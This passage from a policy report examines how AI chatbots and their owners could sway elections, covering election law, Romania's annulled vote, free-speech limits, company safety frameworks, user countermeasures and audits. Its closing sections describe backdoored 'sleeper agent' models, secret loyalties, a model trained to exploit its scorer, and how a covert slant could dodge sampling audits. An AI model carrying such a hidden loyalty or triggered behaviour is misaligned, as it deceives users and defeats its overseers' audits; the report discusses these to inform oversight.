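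Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Small parties lost a lawful way to reach voters, while feeds and chatbots carried on as before. The targeting rules may do little to make campaigns less persuasive, since personalisation made messages only slightly more persuasive in the experiments. The disclosure rules probably matter more, but a network such as LKM, whose clients Anthropic couldn't identify, would ignore them. It is unclear whether the regulation would apply to a company that slanted its own chatbot without being paid to. The definition of political advertising can include unpaid messages designed to influence a vote, but a regulator would have to prove that the slant was designed to do so.

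More than half of US states have laws on AI in elections, nearly all of them about deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos of things that never happened. Texas passed the first in 2019, making it a crime to publish, within 30 days of an election, a deceptive deepfake video intended to influence the result. Other states require a label instead. These laws wouldn't apply to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in its own words.

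In the best-known case, the Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, a political consultant, $6 million for calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. A state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

### Romania cancels an election

A court's most drastic remedy is to cancel the vote. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23%. He had declared no campaign spending. Intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, as well as payments to people who promoted him. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled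 the whole election.

The court gave two main grounds. The campaign had used digital technologies and AI without transparency and in breach of election law, which distorted voters' choices and undermined the candidates' equal chances. It had also relied on undeclared funding. The declassified documents mostly describe coordinated accounts and paid promotion, neither of which needs AI.

Critics objected to the process and the evidence. The court had confirmed the first-round result only four days before it annulled the election on its own initiative. In a January 2025 report prompted by the case, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that a court should annul an election only in very exceptional circumstances, should identify the violations precisely and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. The Commission also acknowledged that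 it is hard to prove an online campaign changed a result. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu to payments by the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate.

No court could have proved the effect in time. The Fox News and NTV studies came years after the elections they examined, and their method would not work here because TikTok reached the whole of Romania at once. If TikTok caused the entire gap of at least 13 points between most polls and the result, its effect was larger than NTV's 8.9 points. That is possible, because exposure can greatly help a little-known candidate in a crowded field, but the polls could also have been wrong. A court in this position can judge whether someone broke the rules, for example by hiding money, much better than it can judge how many votes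 the breach changed.

Election officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. Another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round with 41% but lost the runoff to the centrist Nicușor Dan. The annulment kept Georgescu out of office but didn't reduce the nationalist vote.

### Free speech

American courts have already struck down some laws on election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued over two such laws in California. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that one conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the other with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

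A US law requiring balance would face a constitutional problem. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about campaign spending, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the government may restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively stronger voice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's selection and ranking of posts as protected expression, which a state may not interfere with just to improve ideological balance. The owner of a slanted feed therefore has a strong defence, but it is less clear whether the owner of a slanted chatbot does. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

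U.S. courts have been more willing to uphold limits on media ownership than rules on content. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a rule against owning both a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. The Court relied partly on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which has no equivalent online. But ordinary competition law applies to media companies too, so breaking up a dominant AI and media group would probably be easier to defend in court than telling it what to publish.

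European human rights law gives governments more freedom to regulate the media, and sometimes requires them to act. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy because a company that won a national television licence in 1999 had to wait almost ten years for frequencies, while existing channels kept theirs. The court held that states must ensure that their audiovisual markets are pluralistic in practice.

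American objections also affect European enforcement. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners from entering the country. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Any penalty against OpenAI for political slant would probably meet similar resistance.

### When the regulator is the danger

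The power to restrict dominant media owners can also help concentrate control. In Hungary, the competition authority must follow the state Media Council's opinion on media mergers. According to *A real-life test* (2025), by the Hungarian media monitoring group Mertek, the council seriously abused this power, partly to help pro-government media expand. The government could also exempt a deal from review by declaring it of national strategic importance, as it did in 2018 when a single foundation took over more than 400 pro-government outlets. Hungary's media plurality test, in place for years, may therefore have made concentration worse.

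The risk depends on how much officials can decide case by case. A fixed limit on audience share, or a duty to publish system prompts, gives them little room to help their friends. British ministers have more discretion over media mergers. *UK Culture Secretary Issues Public Interest Intervention Notice* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that the culture secretary ordered a review of Sky's $2.1 billion bid for the broadcaster ITV in November 2026. That summer, the culture secretary had let Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery go ahead without ordering one, according to Telecompaper's *UK Culture Secretary will not intervene as CMA approves Paramount, WBD merger*. The difference may be justified, since ITV is a major source of British news, but it was left to the minister to decide. Officials have the most discretion when they judge whether a chatbot is neutral, as Trump's order on government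 purchases requires.

The Media Freedom Act is meant to limit this danger by forbidding governments to influence editorial decisions and requiring them to distribute state advertising by published criteria. Enforcement is again the weakness. When concerns arose about Slovakia's media regulator in 2026, the Media Board could do little more than publish a statement stressing that regulators must be independent.

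### Publicly funded models

Governments can also fund alternative models instead of restricting the dominant company. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and methods. It was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the data is in languages other than English. The EU is funding OpenEuroLLM, in which about 20 organisations are building open models for European languages, and Singapore funds SEA-LION for South-East Asian languages. Such models could let people check a dominant model's answers against one that no foreign company or government controls.

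How independent a regional AI model is depends on how its developers built it. Recent versions of SEA-LION started from models by Google and Alibaba and may have kept some of those models' values. The Arabic model AceGPT may likewise have kept some of Llama 2's values. Training from scratch avoids this but costs more.

The main objection is that a national model can serve the state that pays for it. A research institute owned by the government of Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon models, and Anthropic linked an influence operation to Emirati officials. Nothing suggests that Falcon was involved in that operation, but users have no reason to expect it to be neutral about the Emirates. A government might not need to give orders for a model to favor it, because where the press isn't free, adding local training text also adds state media.

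The European Media Freedom Act requires governments to protect public broadcasters with open appointments, secure terms of office and predictable funding. It applies to services with editorial responsibility for programmes or publications, so it probably doesn't cover a public chatbot, though legislators could write similar rules for one. Such protections can fail, as when Slovakia's government replaced its public broadcaster with a new one in 2024 and so removed the old broadcaster's head before his term ended.

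Publishing the model behind a public chatbot offers some protection that a broadcaster can't. It lets anyone keep a copy that the government cannot later alter, and it lets outsiders inspect the training data. But most people would use the chatbot through an official website or app, where the operator controls the system prompt.

A public model also needs users. Suppose that in the invented country, where one company's chatbot supplies a quarter of everyone's news, a fifth of the chatbot's users switch to a public model. The company's attention share would fall from 25% to 20%, and the largest lead its owner could overturn would fall from 33 to 25 points. If the government controlled the public model, it could use the model's 5% share to overturn a lead of about 5 points.

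## Company rules and tests of countermeasures

Most people will probably keep using commercial chatbots, so the rules that developers write for themselves matter a lot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published rules on manipulation or political persuasion. These rules restrict the companies' customers more firmly than the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical on each risk, and promised to release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework. Its recent models had already reached medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*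 (2025).

A risk rating one step higher would have blocked a release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) moved persuasion to the company's Model Spec (the public document on how its models should behave), its limits on using its tools for campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The timing doesn't prove why OpenAI made the change, and there is a reasonable argument for it, since harm from persuasion depends heavily on reach, which no test before release can measure. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. But none of the three replacements can stop a release, and two of them apply only to customers.

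The limits on campaigning also seem to depend on catching people who break them. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 and competing models almost never refused to argue for their assigned side.

In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back into its rules under the name "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the EU's code of practice and a Californian law, takes this category from the code and includes influence operations and election interference in it. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the framework's other three risks. For manipulation, it has set no risk tiers, calls its approach exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but without tiers it is hard to see how it could judge that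 manipulation exceeds that level.

Oversight of OpenAI's safety rules is mostly internal. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the newer framework for EU purposes. OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is revising the Preparedness Framework because a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks, a reason unrelated to persuasion.

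### What ChatGPT may say about politics

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest. Only OpenAI can write them, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by those of developers (here, the businesses that build products on its models) and then those of users. Defaults rank lowest, and a model can drop them when the context suggests it should.

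OpenAI (2025) includes among its red lines a promise not to allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec with the previous one and found the red lines unchanged. Under the new version, models should still treat questions objectively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess at one from what it thinks a person wants to hear.

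In one new example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. OpenAI wants the answer to give both the supporters' and the critics' arguments, and marks an answer slanted towards Democrats as bad. It admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document. The Princeton audit, which began two days after this version came out, found that ChatGPT's answers still leaned slightly towards the user's party when memory was on.

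A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models has more freedom, and can use the system prompt to tell the chatbot to take a particular viewpoint. OpenAI encourages these businesses to follow the transparency rules it sets for ChatGPT, but doesn't require it. OpenAI trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. Competition may discourage restrictions that annoy people, but users won't leave a chatbot over a slant they haven't noticed.

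OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use ChatGPT's system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity. Of everything OpenAI has published, this comes closest to ruling out what Musk's company did with Grok. The promise doesn't cover training data or later adjustment, either of which can slant a model without any prompt.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

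Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google added harmful manipulation to its own, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The research behind the threshold includes experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, in which 46% of a policy's opponents switched sides after talking to Gemini. Google calls the threshold exploratory and attaches no number to it, so Google decides whether a change of that size is substantial.

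Google's rule has more force than OpenAI's because it could stop a release. If a model crosses the threshold, the company has to build safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model to outside users.

Two provisions weaken this. When judging the risk, Google may take into account that a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. If every company reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. Approval is also required only for external release, so Google could use the model internally without it.

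The framework's definition of misuse is a bigger limitation. Google defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders. Those controls could catch a rogue employee, but they would do nothing about an order from the company's leaders, who also decide who has access.

A threshold based on how much a model can change each user's beliefs also misses much of an owner's power, which comes from how many people use the model. A chatbot that shifted each user by 1 point, as in Kalla's experiment, would probably never count as substantially changing beliefs, but it could decide a close election if most voters used it every day.

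### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude on a long document it calls a constitution, which it published in January 2026. Anthropic puts more weight on character and judgement than OpenAI, which mostly writes rules of action, and thezvi thinks this difference has widened.

Under the constitution, Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's reason, and it should treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. By default, it should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Operators can change some defaults, for example to have Claude write one-sided arguments for debate practice.

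A separate passage deals with illegitimate concentrations of power. Like Hadshar, Anthropic worries that AI could remove the check that comes from needing many people's cooperation. It therefore asks Claude to act as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to courts, elections and a free press, and whether the action is done openly. Examples of illegitimate methods include large-scale disinformation to manipulate an election.

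Anthropic's constitution is the most direct of the three companies' attempts to restrain the developer itself, but it has gaps. It covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, so the company could train a specialised model without it. Anthropic also writes the constitution and can change it. Claude can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises it as one. Claude rewrote thousands of articles for the LKM network, and each request may have looked like ordinary editing. A company that wanted to slant the news could divide the work in the same way.

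| Document | What it covers | Could it stop a release? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | How models handle political questions and manipulation | No | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Influence operations and election interference | In principle, but it sets no threshold | OpenAI, overseen by its boards |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Models that can substantially change beliefs | Yes | Google's internal governance bodies |
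| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Manipulation by Claude, and its help with seizing power | No | Anthropic |

Self-imposed rules still help, because employees can cite them when they object to an order and journalists can use them to show that a company broke its word. But they help only if someone finds out that a rule is being broken, and a slanted chatbot leaves much less evidence than a banned customer's account does.

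### Can people protect themselves?

If developers can't be relied on to police themselves, users might still be able to resist AI persuasion. Researchers have tested several ways to help them do so, with mostly disappointing results.

The simplest countermeasure is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human expert did, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although more than nine in ten participants believed them. Hackenburg and colleagues also consider the evidence weak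 that people discount arguments once they know an AI made them.

Disclosure during a conversation might work better, since people have more time to become suspicious. But the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments shifted voting intentions even though participants knew the chatbots' purpose. Those experiments had no comparison group that was not told, so the shift might have been larger without the disclosure.

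Warnings work somewhat better when they give people a reason for distrust, such as the claim of party bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested. Another approach teaches people to spot manipulation in general. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, used short videos that explained tricks such as emotionally loaded language and false dilemmas. When the videos ran as YouTube advertisements, viewers tested within a day were about 5% better at recognising the tricks. This training may not help much against a chatbot, because learning to notice fearmongering gives people no reason to object to a polite list of facts.

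Fact-checking targets inaccurate claims directly, but users are bad at doing it themselves. In the June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, so knowledge gave only a little protection.

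Checking the model works better in at least one setting. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracy theories. Conspiracy theories are an easy case because they are mostly false, which leaves a model restricted to the truth with little to support them. Most political positions have many true facts in their favor, so a fact-checker would make a one-sided case for a tax cut more accurate but no less one-sided.

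Offering people a second model that argues the other side would deal with one-sidedness. The best-known experiment of this kind comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they hadn't read, while two models that had read the story argued for different answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after the debate, compared with 60% without any help. Unlike most political disputes, these questions had correct answers, and the models could quote the story as proof. The result is still encouraging because the people deciding knew far less than either debater. The large political experiments used one persuader at a time, so nobody knows how much of their effect would remain against an equally good opponent.

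The opponent also has to be independent, because a company that slanted its chatbot could supply a weak opponent. A user would then have to seek out a rival's product to hear the best opposing case.

Limiting the AI to human speed and length was the most effective of these measures in a direct test, removing its whole lead over coached debaters. But participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher on seeming human, so a speed limit could make covert accounts harder to spot. Conversations with the slowed AI lasted about as long as those with the unrestricted AI, which suggests that people would put up with the delay. However, users asking for a recipe or a contract would not want to wait a minute and a half for 50 words, and a developer would have to impose the limit on its own product.

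### Looking inside the developer

Outsiders can check a developer in three ways, by reading its system prompts, by testing its answers and by examining the model itself.

Companies can publish their prompts with little effort. xAI's record with Grok shows that a published prompt can be incomplete, and that a model may defer to its owner without being told to. Outsiders could partly verify a prompt by giving it to the version of the model that businesses use and comparing the answers with the public chatbot's. Different answers would suggest that the published prompt was incomplete, though the company could also be using a different model for the chatbot.

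*SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models followed their makers' own published rules. Anthropic's best model complied 84% of the time and OpenAI's 79%, but OpenAI's scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. For these headline scores, the answers were judged by a second AI model from the same company as the model under test. This is a reasonable way to catch a company contradicting itself, but a judge with the same slant as the tested model would miss that slant.

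The companies also test themselves for political slant. In October 2025 OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of bias. That estimate covers every answer, including recipes and computer code, so if 1% of answers concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased. A month later, Anthropic gave several companies' models 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same thing from opposing political sides, and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed on 94% of them. Both tests concentrated on American politics, so neither would have found the difference between Chinese and English answers that Waight and colleagues measured. Audits across languages still come mainly from academics, who have no right to advance access and must pay for their own queries.

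A determined owner could also hide from an audit by slanting only a few conversations. Suppose that the chatbot pushes the owner's view on one undecided voter in 100. An auditor who samples 200 such voters' conversations has a chance of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

of including at least one slanted conversation. If the owner targets one in 1,000, the chance falls to 18%. The auditor would also have to recognise the slant in a single conversation. Targeting so few people reduces the owner's gain too, so audits can limit the size of a covert slant even when they can't rule one out.

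### Hidden loyalties

The hardest case is a model trained, rather than prompted, to serve its owner. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call this a secret loyalty, meaning that the model appears to serve everyone while advancing the interests of one person or small group. They worry mainly about AI systems in armies and governments, and about loyal systems that pass their loyalty on to the successors they build. They recommend that developers publish rules against helping with coups and let independent experts test models for secret loyalties.

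A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult could likewise behave impeccably for years and shift its answers only in the last week of a close election. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed that something similar is technically possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

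Auditors' chances of finding such a loyalty depend on their access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then challenged four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer can, failed. The test involved only one model and four teams, and the auditors knew there was something to find, but it suggests that outsiders normally have the kind of access least likely to expose a hidden loyalty.

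Outsiders could still look for crude cases by asking a chatbot about a merger that would benefit its owner, then asking the same question with a rival's name swapped in, and repeating this in several languages. Finding subtler cases would require the company to open its training records to outsiders. None of the three companies promises this in the documents above. But the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, so European inspectors could in principle do what the three successful teams did.
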